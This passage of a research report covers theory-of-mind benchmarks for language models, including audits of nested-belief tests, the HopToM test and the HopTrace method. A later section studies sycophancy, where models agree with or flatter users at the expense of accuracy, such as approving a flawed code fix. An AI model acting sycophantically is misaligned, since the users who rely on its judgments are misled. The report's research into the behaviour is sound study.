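| 2nd | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 3rd | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 4th | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 5th | 93% | 71% | 82% |

Street and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4 and adults at the top level, which they call sixth order, though they conclude that GPT-4 does better there. GPT-4 was right in 52 of 56 cases and people in 46, but those cases were only 14 statements presented in four ways. One level down, people did significantly better than GPT-4.

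Street and colleagues compared models with the majority human answer to each statement, taken from about 50 people in each of the four conditions, so the human scores don't describe a typical adult. If each person had a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 50 would be right about nine times out of ten. GPT-4 therefore matched a group's majority answer, which is usually harder to match than one person's when most people are right.

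### How many events does a question depend on?

Both tests count the minds in a question, which can overstate how many separate beliefs a respondent has to track. In the earlier cake example, one shared event was enough to determine where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, so the question's effective order was only one.

The same question can also depend on four events. Suppose all four are in the kitchen and see the cake in the fridge, and then Dan leaves. Amy, Ben and Carol watch it go into the cupboard, and Carol leaves. Amy and Ben watch it go into the oven, and Ben leaves. Amy then puts it in a tin. The last event that each group shared settles a different part of the chain:

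| Part of the chain | Last event that settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amy thinks | Amy moves the cake alone | Tin |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks | Amy and Ben see it moved | Oven |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks | Amy, Ben and Carol see it moved | Cupboard |
| The whole chain | All four see it in the fridge | Fridge |

A question has full effective order when a different event settles each prefix, as in the table.

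Full effective order doesn't rule out every shortcut. In the kitchen story, a reader who ignores Amy, Ben and Carol and asks only where Dan thinks the cake is will also say "the fridge". That shortcut fails if Dan secretly watched the last move through the window, because he then knows about the tin. But a reader who tracks only what Carol thinks Dan thinks still gets the right answer.

You and colleagues calculated the effective order of Hi-ToM's questions from the scripts' records of who did what:

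| Order of Hi-ToM question | Average effective order | Full effective order | Answer matches a shorter prefix or the real location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1.40 | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| 3rd | 1.68 | 9.2% | 79.2% |
| 4th | 2.07 | 2.5% | 85.0% |

Only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions depend on four distinct events. In the pear story without Aiden's final claim, for example, one such question is where Aiden thinks Benjamin thinks Charlotte thinks Emma thinks the pear is. Aiden's own move determines where he thinks it is, but Emma's move determines the answer at every deeper level, because nobody touched the pear between her departure and Benjamin's. The effective order is therefore two. Most of the lost levels in Hi-ToM are lost because an extra person saw the same event as somebody else, or because people left at different times while the object stayed put.

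The tests ToMi and ExploreToM have the same weakness at second order, their highest level. Full effective order is present in 36.2% of ToMi's second-order questions and 6.6% of ExploreToM's location questions.

Hi-ToM's answer key is also inconsistent. The dataset includes each question in two prompt formats, and for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions, the key gives different answers for the two copies. A model that gives the same answer to both copies of each question can't score above 77% at fourth order on the full set.

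The statements in Street et al.'s test are shallower still. You et al. used a language model to identify the events behind each statement, since handwritten stories have no record of actions to compute from. At the top level, where GPT-4 scored 93%, the statements contain chains of only three or four minds, and their average effective order is 2.00. The original count included every mental verb, even those in clauses joined by "and", much as in the earlier question about who wanted to marry Susan. No statement above level three in the original numbering (second order here) has full effective order. Of the 21 true statements with chains of three or more minds, 10 concern a nested belief that the story states explicitly.

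GPT-4's result was real, but it doesn't show that the model or the people it matched could work through five levels of belief.

### A test with a separate event for every level

You and colleagues then built their own test, HopToM, by deciding who would see what before writing any text. They began with ten designs, using devices such as a secret observer, a person who is present but not paying attention, and an honest mistake in passing on news. They turned each design into ten stories with different names, settings and objects. Each story exists both as prose and as a script with dialogue, for a total of 200 texts.

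Every text has one question at each order from first to fifth. The researchers checked by hand that each question has full effective order, and they call these certified questions. Every text also has four controls, one for each order from second to fifth. Each control names as many minds as the certified question at its order but can be answered by an easier route. Most controls depend on fewer events, and the rest have the same answer as a simpler question. Respondents write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

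The table gives scores on the certified questions. The first five rows are for models that answered directly, without extended reasoning.

| Respondent | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
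| Average of the four | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Average, prompted to work step by step (prose only) | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Average, extended reasoning switched on | – | – | – | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| People, three stories, no rereading | 58.3% | 31.7% | 58.3% | 6.7% | 11.7% |

Extended reasoning affects accuracy as much as depth does. The same four models were right about three times as often at fourth order with extended reasoning (60.5% and 57.9%) as without it (20.0% and 21.9%). Many current models reason before they answer, so the higher figures are a better guide to what they can do. Even with reasoning, the models got about two in five fourth-order questions wrong.

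The human figures come from a small pilot. Twenty people recruited through a Chinese survey panel each read three stories and answered all 27 questions about them. They couldn't look back at a story while answering, whereas the models had the full text. People scored only 58.3% at first order, which suggests that many had forgotten who saw what. Their 6.7% at fourth order represents 4 correct answers out of 60. The pilot therefore can't show whether models are better than people at reasoning about nested beliefs. But forgetting probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, because Wilson and colleagues' participants got only 15% to 17% on fifth-order questions with the story still on the screen.

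People did much better on the fourth-order controls, at 41.7%, so they benefited from having an easier route. The models benefited less. From second to fifth order, each model averaged about 4 to 11 points higher on the controls than on the certified questions, although the control figures cover only the prose versions. The controls depend on far fewer events, about 2.2 on average compared with 3.5, so we would expect a larger gap if keeping events apart were the main difficulty. Much of the difficulty for models that answer directly must come from something both kinds of question require, such as following a complicated story.

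The answer format also affects accuracy, with a large effect for one model. When You and colleagues gave the models seven answer options for each question about the prose stories, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 92.4% across certified questions and controls. GPT-6 Sol barely changed, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 34.2% to 44.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 36.2% to 30.0%.

The researchers point out that answer options can provide clues and let a model eliminate wrong answers. That doesn't seem enough to explain Claude's 89.2% on the certified questions alone, because every wrong option except "I don't know" was a state mentioned in the story. The wrong options could include the object's real location and the answers to shorter chains. Whatever the reason, Claude's 16.0% at fourth order is a poor measure of the most it could work out from the same stories.

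Models can still get some certified questions right by answering a simpler question, such as where the object really is or what the first or last person named believes. On certified questions of second order and above, two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, scored 64% and 56% when a simpler question had the same answer. Both scored 10% when no simpler question did.

### Does a constant error rate fit?

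The earlier model of independent steps predicts an accuracy of q^k at order k. The first-order score gives q, and with it a prediction for every deeper level:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, predicted | – | 54% | 40% | 29% | 21% |
| Average, actual | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol, predicted | – | 85% | 78% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Sol, actual | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
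| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, predicted | – | 36% | 22% | 13% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, actual | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

The models' average accuracy is within about 10 points of the formula's prediction at every level, partly because overestimates for some models offset underestimates for others. GPT-6 Sol does far worse than its first-order score predicts, with 32.5% at fourth order instead of 72%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro does better than predicted at every level. The formula also fails for models that work step by step. They average 90.3% at first order, so the formula predicts 66% at fourth order, but they get 39.3%.

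The average drops sharply at second order, hardly changes at third, drops sharply again at fourth and then levels off, so it doesn't fall by a steady ratio either. GPT-6 Sol, Claude and Gemini all show big drops at second and fourth order, and so do the people in the pilot, whose third-order score was as high as their first. Rising noise or accumulating bias would not produce a recovery at third order. A more likely explanation is that the questions at some levels happen to be harder, since all 200 at each order come from only ten designs.

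You and colleagues suggest that the slight rise at fifth order comes from models naming an early location. It may also reflect how the questions were built. Each added mind takes the reader back to an earlier event, as in the kitchen story, so the fifth-order answer comes from one of the earliest events. The rise could also be chance, since it averages 1.9 points, about the random variation expected from 800 answers at each level. With extended reasoning on, the score fell slightly between fourth and fifth order.

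The drop between those two reasoning scores, from 60.5% to 57.9%, is a loss of about 4% of the correct answers. If the models lost the same share at every level, they would have scored 84% at fourth order. Most of their errors must therefore come from something other than a small, equal risk at each level, unless the early-location shortcut hides a steeper fall.

### Newer models on the older test

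Two other papers tested newer models on Hi-ToM. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 80 questions at each order and prompted models to work step by step. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat older models, some of which are built to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Study | 0 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
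| Gemini 3 Flash | Lei and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 93% | 85% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 | Lei and colleagues | 100% | 95% | 89% | 84% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | Lei and colleagues | 100% | 89% | 60% | 69% | 71% |
| Gemma 4 | Lei and colleagues | 100% | 94% | 65% | 63% | 59% |
| o3 (reasoning) | Gong and colleagues | 100% | 91% | 73% | 63% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | Gong and colleagues | 98% | 69% | 57% | 41% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gong and colleagues | 98% | 65% | 60% | 63% | 61% |
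| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Gong and colleagues | 99% | 76% | 51% | 29% | 20% |

The newest models' accuracy falls much less steeply with each order than GPT-4's did in 2023, and for several models it levels off after second order. This fits the audit, which found that the effective order of Hi-ToM questions rises only from 1.40 for second-order questions to 2.07 for fourth-order ones. GPT-5.4 did better at fourth order than at second. Lei and colleagues got 100% at every order from both GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 with a more structured method, which writes out each character's view of events in turn. Those scores are impressive, but hardly any Hi-ToM questions test four separate levels.

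In tests by Gong and colleagues, reasoning often made models worse at high orders, which seems to contradict the HopToM results. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, scored 20% at fourth order, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, scored 61%. Raising o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest cut its overall score from 84% to 69%. They attribute these results to a collapse in long reasoning about other minds.

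Their settings suggest a simpler explanation, that many of these errors may be responses that were cut off before reaching an answer. Where they could, they limited each response to 2,048 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. That is very roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters in English, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers were concentrated at lengths of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. The limit would also explain why performance improved when Gong and colleagues stopped some models' reasoning early and made them answer. In contrast, You and colleagues found large gains from reasoning.

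Answer options affected DeepSeek-R1 and Claude in opposite ways. When Gong and colleagues removed the options, DeepSeek-R1's overall score rose from 55% to 69%. A small model without extended reasoning did slightly worse without them. A score on nested beliefs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the answer format and how much reasoning the model could do.

### The first two levels

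Current models handle first- and second-order beliefs well in short stories, and these are the levels that matter most in ordinary cases of being observed. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) tested models on stories in which one character has a false belief about a colour and another knows the truth. The models had to say what the second character thinks the first believes. Frontier models made no errors, and even a model with 7 billion parameters was right 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Models without training to follow instructions failed at every size tested.

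This is far higher than the 44.6% average on HopToM's second-order questions, partly because HopToM's stories have more events to follow and partly because the colour question has a shortcut. The right answer is what the first character really believes, so a model could ignore the other character and still get full marks. Near-perfect scores on such questions show that a model can separate a belief from reality, but not that it can keep two people's beliefs apart.

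Even at first order, accuracy depends on the setting. Lei and colleagues also tested their four models on BigToM, a set of short stories about a single character's belief, and on FanToM, which uses conversations that people join and leave. With step-by-step prompting, the models answered 93% to 99% of the BigToM questions correctly, but only 64% to 89% of the first-order FanToM questions. Three of the four did better on FanToM at second order than at first, so the difficulty didn't come from the added level of nesting. Some errors came from assuming that a latecomer had heard what the others said earlier. A model writing to Dana could similarly assume that she had read a discussion of the untested fix from before she joined the project.

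## Where do language models go wrong when beliefs are nested?

To answer a question about nested beliefs in a story, a model must record who saw each event and who knew that they saw it, find the event that determines the belief in question, and take the answer from that event. A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed, but the evidence so far suggests that models rarely fail at the last one. Models that answer directly often choose the wrong event. When a program finds the event for them, the remaining errors come from faulty records.

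### Recording and lookup tested apart

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, tested recording on its own. They gave eight models, including GPT-4o, stories from ToMi and conversations from FanToM, and asked who had perceived each sentence. The models were right about 78% of the sentences in the stories and 93% in the conversations. The researchers then gave the models a correct list of who had perceived what and asked about beliefs. The list hardly helped with false beliefs, which suggests that the lookup is the weak spot.

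Even at 78% accuracy per sentence, recording a ten-sentence story produces about two mistakes. The lists also left out who knew that somebody else had perceived an event, which is needed to answer nested questions.

Gong and colleagues sorted the errors of reasoning models into types, including losing track of who could observe what and answering about the wrong person. To learn what produces a model's written answers, researchers have to intervene while the model is running, because sorting the answers can't show this.

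### The right answer to a shorter question

You et al. tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, two models whose inner workings anyone can inspect, on questions from HopToM. Both models answered without reasoning first. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers to certified questions and 50% of Qwen's were the answer to a shorter prefix. On second-order questions, most errors gave the real belief of the last person named. For example, when asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, a model would say where Ben actually thinks it is.

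These percentages are weak evidence by themselves. A fourth-order question has three shorter prefixes, which can all have different answers. In a story with six places, up to three of the five wrong places are therefore the right answer to a shorter prefix. A model that picked a wrong place at random would match one of these up to 60% of the time, so Qwen's 50% may be due to chance.

Attention blocking gives better evidence. A language model represents each word of a text as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Attention lets the numbers at one word draw on those at earlier words. You et al. blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph of the story, changed nothing else, and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell.

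When a model answered correctly, blocking the paragraph that settles the full question typically cut the probability of that answer by a factor of about 18 million in Gemma and 180,000 in Qwen. Blocking all the paragraphs behind the shorter prefixes together cut it by a factor of only about 3 in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. The models therefore relied on one event and made little use of the events behind the intermediate beliefs.

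When a wrong answer matched a shorter prefix, the paragraph corresponding to that prefix mattered most in 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen's. Blocking the paragraph needed for the correct answer made almost no difference.

Part of this result is unsurprising, since the paragraph in which the cake goes into the cupboard is the obvious place for a model to get the answer "the cupboard." The models read the wrong event correctly, and the right event played almost no part in their answers. This suggests that they weren't weighing the two events and narrowly choosing the wrong one, but it doesn't prove that they followed a shorter chain of beliefs.

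You and colleagues also used activation patching, which moves information instead of blocking it. They ran a model on two third-order questions that differed in one name, copied the model's internal numbers for one word at one layer from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. Information about each person went directly from that person's name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. Information about Amy, for example, did not pass through Ben's name and then Carol's, as it might have if the model worked along the chain one mind at a time.

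So there is little sign of a chain of steps in which a mistake about Amy leads to a bigger one about Carol. You et al. caution that the test doesn't rule out intermediate steps. The models may also do some of the reasoning while reading the story, before they reach the question.

When the models were given seven answer options, Gemma's accuracy rose from 33% to 45% and Qwen's from 25% to 37%, but their correct answers depended much less on the paragraph they needed. At fifth order, blocking that paragraph reduced the probability of Qwen's correct answers only about threefold, which suggests that Qwen was partly eliminating options. A correct multiple-choice answer is therefore weaker evidence of a successful lookup than a correct answer given without options.

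### How a lookup works inside a model

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced successful lookups in detail. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. Llama-3-70B appears to find the answer in four steps:

1. As it reads, the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second in the story.
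2. At the word "beer", it stores the labels for Bob and the bottle beside the label for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, copies of their labels reach the end of the question. The model looks back for the place where it stored matching labels, and collects the drink's label, "first".
4. It uses that label to look back again, this time to the word "beer" itself, and gives this as the answer.

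Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. It works like a cloakroom, where the ticket and the coat have the same number. If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model makes another label for that sentence, uses it to retrieve information about Carla, and then credits Bob with knowing what is in the cup.

The best evidence for the labels is a wrong answer from an experiment with two stories, one where the correct answer was coffee and one where it was tea. The researchers copied the numbers at the end of the question from the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this late in the network, the answer changed to tea. When they did it earlier, the answer became beer, which was wrong for both stories. At that stage the numbers carried only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the coffee story was beer.

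Lookbacks could explain how shorter-prefix errors arise. If the search starts with only part of the chain, it will find a real event and return a sensible answer to a different question. This is a conjecture, because Prakash and colleagues studied first-order questions about two characters and used only cases that the model answered correctly, so their results explain the model's successes better than its failures.

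Longer texts can also disrupt lookups without any nesting. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested models on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". When a list had 20 entries, position labels worked well near the beginning and end, but in one small model they determined only about 20% of answers in the middle, and many of the others came from nearby entries. Models partly made up for this with more direct links between the words, so the four steps above probably don't fully explain how models handle a text with many events.

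*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* gives a different explanation of how a model might answer from the wrong person's point of view. Its experiments separate a part of the model that holds a value, such as a colour, from a part that selects whose view to read. When the researchers copied the selecting part from a question about belief into one that the models would otherwise answer with the real colour, the models gave the believed colour every time. A model could therefore store every colour correctly and still answer from the wrong view.

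In preliminary tests, second-order beliefs used the same store as first-order ones but had their own selector. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele and Wen, 2026) reports that combining other contexts, such as pictures and beliefs, also produces a new selector over the same store.

Sometimes a model needs only a cue to select the right belief. Two models without training to follow instructions scored 11% and 37% on second-order questions after seeing examples. They scored 99% and 100% when the prompt set out two steps, first what Ben believes and then what Anna thinks Ben believes. The test was lenient, because the answer to the first step was also the answer to the question.

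### Letting a program do the lookup

In HopTrace, a method by You and colleagues, a language model reads the story once and writes a list of records. Each record gives a place, who saw the object there, and who knew that the others had seen it. A program then answers any number of questions from the records.

In a variation on the earlier kitchen story, Dan, Carol and Ben leave one at a time. Someone moves the cake from the fridge after Dan leaves and again after each of the others leaves, first to the cupboard, then to the oven and finally to a tin. Dan watches the move to the cupboard through the window, and nobody notices him.

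| Record | Place | Who saw it together | Who saw it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fridge | Amy, Ben, Carol, Dan | – |
| 2 | Cupboard | Amy, Ben, Carol | Dan |
| 3 | Oven | Amy, Ben | – |
| 4 | Tin | Amy | – |

The question is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. For each prefix of this chain of names (Amy, then Amy and Ben, and so on), the program searches backward from the latest record until it finds one that supports the prefix. A record supports a prefix if the first person saw the event, knew that the second saw it, knew that the second knew that the third saw it, and so on.

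| Prefix | Records rejected | Record used | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy thinks | None | 4 | Tin |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks | 4 | 3 | Oven |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks | 4, 3 | 2 | Cupboard |
| The whole chain | 4, 3, 2 | 1 | Fridge |

The program rejects record 2 for the whole chain because Carol doesn't know that Dan was watching. Only the last search gives the answer. The earlier searches let a person check how the program treated each shorter chain, but a mistake in one can't affect the next.

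A simpler rule would give the wrong answer. It starts with Amy's latest information, record 4, then takes Ben's latest at or before that point, then Carol's, then Dan's. This leads from record 4 to 3 to 2, where it stops because Dan saw the cake go into the cupboard. The rule therefore answers "the cupboard", which is where Dan thinks the cake is, but not where Carol thinks he thinks it is.

### HopTrace against two earlier methods

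In *TimeToM*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a model to number the sentences of a story and list the ones each character knew about. To find where John thinks Bob will look, they took the sentences on both characters' lists and asked where Bob would look if he knew only about those. This raised GPT-4's accuracy on ToMi's second-order questions from 79% to 95%. But the overlap between lists doesn't show whether one person knew that another was watching. In the kitchen story, all four people's lists include the move to the cupboard, so this rule alone would give the wrong answer.

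RecToM, the structured method that Lei and colleagues used on Hi-ToM, builds Amy's view of the whole story, then builds Ben's view from Amy's, Carol's from Ben's and Dan's from Carol's. It then answers the question from the last view, as though that view were reality. Amy never noticed Dan at the window, so her view leaves out what he saw. RecToM should therefore answer "the fridge" if the model builds each view correctly.

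You et al. compared the methods on certified questions about HopToM's prose stories. The table gives the average for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to work step by step | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| TimeToM | 72.5% | 67.5% | 45.8% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| RecToM | 74.5% | 64.8% | 49.0% | 45.0% | 41.3% |
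| HopTrace | 91.8% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% |

HopTrace was far ahead from third order onwards but no better than TimeToM at second order, the level that matters more in cases like Dana's. It also helped models that used extended reasoning, raising their average by about 23 points at fourth order, to 83.2%, and by about 28 points at fifth, to 85.8%.

HopTrace also used fewer tokens, about 4,200 per story to answer nine questions, while TimeToM used about 86,000 and RecToM about 165,000 to answer five. Most of the difference comes from reading the story only once for all the questions, so it would be smaller for a single question.

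The two older methods may have done worse in this comparison than they could have. With Gemini 3 Flash, RecToM scored 98.5% on Hi-ToM when Lei and colleagues ran it, but 67.5% when You and colleagues did. Lei and colleagues used a smaller set of questions, and You and colleagues adapted the prompts. Hi-ToM's inconsistent answer key may explain some of the gap, but probably not all 31 points. HopTrace's lead over RecToM is therefore less certain than its lead over ordinary step-by-step prompting.

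### How many errors start in the records?

You et al. changed one part of HopTrace at a time. The full method answered about 73% of the 900 questions about prose stories correctly. It scored lower on the controls (about 68%) than on the certified questions (about 77%).

| Change to HopTrace | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Records list who saw each event, but not who knew about whom | 23.5 points |
| The program uses the simpler rule, stepping back from person to person | 39.9 points |
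| The model searches the records itself, instead of the program | 20.4 points |

These losses measure how much HopTrace relies on each part. They add up to more than 73 points, so they can't be separate shares of the models' errors. The simpler rule does so badly partly because it can't handle the secret observers in HopToM's stories.

The third change tests the models more directly. Given the records and the rule, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 searched the records almost as well as the program did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 29.2% and Gemini 3 Flash to 34.4%.

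When the researchers replaced the models' records with correct ones, accuracy on a set of 90 questions rose from 73.1% to 100%. The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the test's answers follow from the same records by the same rule. The original score is more informative because the program made no lookup errors, so faulty records must account for the 27% of answers that were wrong.

Tests on the two open models also suggest that the errors come from the records. The record HopTrace used depended on the right paragraph of the story in 89% of cases when it answered correctly, but in only 13% to 26% when it answered wrongly. Qwen often failed to record that somebody had watched unnoticed, or that others wrongly believed somebody had seen an event. HopTrace raised Qwen's accuracy on all of HopToM's questions from 25.3% to only 38.7%, while Gemma's rose from 33.2% to 67.7%.

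The four leading models got 45% of the certified questions wrong when they worked step by step and 23% wrong with HopTrace. So about half of their errors disappeared when a program did the lookup, and faulty records probably explain most of the rest. This split between lookup errors and faulty records is uncertain, because writing records may also make a model track the story more carefully.

Jung and colleagues found that recording was the easier job, but their models only had to say who perceived each sentence. HopTrace scores 23.5 points lower when it doesn't record who knew about whom, so this seems to be the harder part of recording, and their test left it out.

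### Which errors compound?

Errors compound when each step works from the result of the one before. RecToM works this way, and Lei and colleagues warn that errors can spread from one view to the next. TimeToM combines several lists, and Hou and colleagues note that mistakes in the lists make a wrong overlap much more likely. Errors can also compound when a model writes out its reasoning one mind at a time. In You and colleagues' comparison, all three approaches lost accuracy between first and fifth order, as we would expect if errors compound, although harder stories or lookups could also contribute.

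Even then, some early mistakes don't change the final answer. Suppose a model using RecToM wrongly infers that Ben missed the move to the oven. It will be wrong about where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. But Carol and Dan had already left the room, so the model will still answer "the fridge" to the full question.

One early mistake in the record can make many answers wrong. If the model wrongly records that Dan was still in the room when the cake went into the cupboard, HopTrace will answer "the cupboard" to the full question. It will give the same wrong answer when asked where Amy thinks Dan thinks the cake is, or where Carol thinks Dan thinks it is. Like the shared false premise in the earlier model, the mistake doesn't grow as the question gets longer.

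HopTrace's scores don't fall steadily with depth, and the fifth-order score is 14 points above the second-order one. One possible reason is that fifth-order answers come from some of the earliest events in the stories, which may be easier to record because fewer people have left by then.

Shorter-prefix errors don't require compounding either, because the model picks one wrong event but reads it correctly. A longer chain has more prefixes, which give the model more wrong events to pick from. These errors can become more common with depth even if no mistake leads to another, so falling accuracy alone doesn't show that errors compound.

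### What the tests leave out

The attention blocking and patching experiments tested two models that answered without reasoning first. Models that reason at length may fail in other ways, such as making a mistake early in their written reasoning and building on it.

HopTrace's records also contain only definite beliefs about specified things, such as where a cake is. They can't represent that Dana is 80% sure the fix works, how much she trusts the model, or what she might infer from the tone of its note. The stories also usually make clear who was in the room. RecToM relies on the task to supply rules about who can observe what, but nobody supplies rules about what a busy reviewer observes.

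None of these tests makes the model a character in the story. To judge whether Dana thinks it expects her not to check, the model would need a record of what she has seen it do. If that record is missing, even perfect lookup can't make up for it.

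## Does sycophancy come from misreading the user?

Misreading the user seems to explain only part of sycophancy. On factual questions, models appear to defer mainly because they treat the user's claim as better evidence than it is. On personal questions, they tend to assume, often correctly, that the user wants reassurance. Telling a model more about the user can even make it more sycophantic.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions for it: the user gives a cue, such as an opinion; the answer shifts towards that cue; and the shift makes the answer less sound. Suppose Dana asks the model to review a fix she wrote, adding that she is sure it works. If the model would otherwise have pointed out a rounding error but instead says the fix looks good, its answer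 meets all three conditions. It would not be sycophantic to agree with her when she is right, or to tell her about the error kindly.

### What would the model have to believe?

If sycophancy rested on a picture of Dana's mind, the model would need three beliefs about her and would have to act on them.

| Link | Order | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Dana thinks the fix works | 1st | Users in most tests state their view, so models have little to infer |
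| Dana wants the model to agree | 1st | Researchers have asked models what users want, and have altered the assumption |
| Dana will think less of the model if it disagrees | 1st | No direct test, but studies of users show how far it would be true |
| The model agrees in order to avoid this | – | One test, on multiple-choice questions |

The third belief is a metaperception, but all three are first-order and none is nested in another. Mistakes can still add up across the links, as in the earlier model of independent steps. The model would hold a second-order belief if, for example, it expected Dana to take criticism as a sign that it thinks she is careless. None of the studies below measures how many levels of nesting sycophancy involves.

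### Do people reward agreement?

The best-known explanation is that models learn sycophancy from human ratings. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that people, and models trained to predict people's ratings, tended to prefer answers that affirmed the user.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this preference in three collections of human choices between answers. An AI grader scored how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

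| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and a tie was the most common result in all three collections. Much of the preference comes from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website where people compare models, clearly favoured agreement with bad moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these choices, so they can't say how far training would amplify a small preference.

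The researchers trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had another model write scoring instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." After 1,000 training steps, versions trained towards these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for versions trained towards their opposites. The gap was 0.3 points at step 10, so training widened it. However, a version trained with neutral instructions agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so the instructions explain little of the behaviour.

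A model trained on ratings could learn to agree because agreement scored well, without any view of the user's mind. It could also learn to work out what each user wants and supply it. Both would earn the same reward, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change what the model believes about the user and see whether its answers change.

### Too much weight on the user's word

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that deference to false claims has less to do with the user than people suppose. Models routinely revise their answers when a prompt contains new information. On this view, factual sycophancy is the same process, except that the model gives an unsupported claim too much weight.

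The researchers tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They then added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong option and varied who the sentence was attributed to. Models switched to the wrong option far more often when the sentence cited a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, than when the user stated it as a personal belief. They also switched more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and another source backed different wrong options and a model changed its answer, it more often chose the option backed by whichever of the two seemed more trustworthy.

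Another experiment tested whether the effect of a user's false claim depends on who will see the answer. In one condition, the models were told that the user would see the answer and could reply. In the other, they were told that only a private grader would see it. The false claim had about the same effect in both. The models had understood the difference, because they used it in a separate task where the best choice depended on who would receive the response.

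This is good evidence that the models weren't agreeing because they expected the user to react, but weaker evidence about whether they seek approval in general. Both prompts said that only correctness counted and the user's approval would not affect the score, so neither gave the models a reason to please anyone. The answer was a single letter, so the models couldn't flatter the user or soften a criticism. If the models learned to agree from human ratings, they could also keep doing so when no user is watching.

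Models followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than when the user passed on what a friend or another person had said. This could reflect some approval-seeking, or models may simply give more weight to first-hand statements than to second-hand ones.

Shapira and colleagues also modified two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each, they set 1,000 of the model's billions of adjustable numbers to zero, choosing those whose removal should make sycophantic answers less likely. Sycophancy fell and general abilities hardly changed, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the team repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 numbers were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so deference and ordinary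 updating depend on only some of the same numbers.

A low sycophancy score can therefore be a sign of stubbornness. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates rose to 27% and 98%.

A model that gives a claim too much weight can still be misreading the user, by overestimating what the user knows. If it overrates Dana's knowledge of the billing program, it may defer to her without trying to please her.

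### How far should an opinion move a model?

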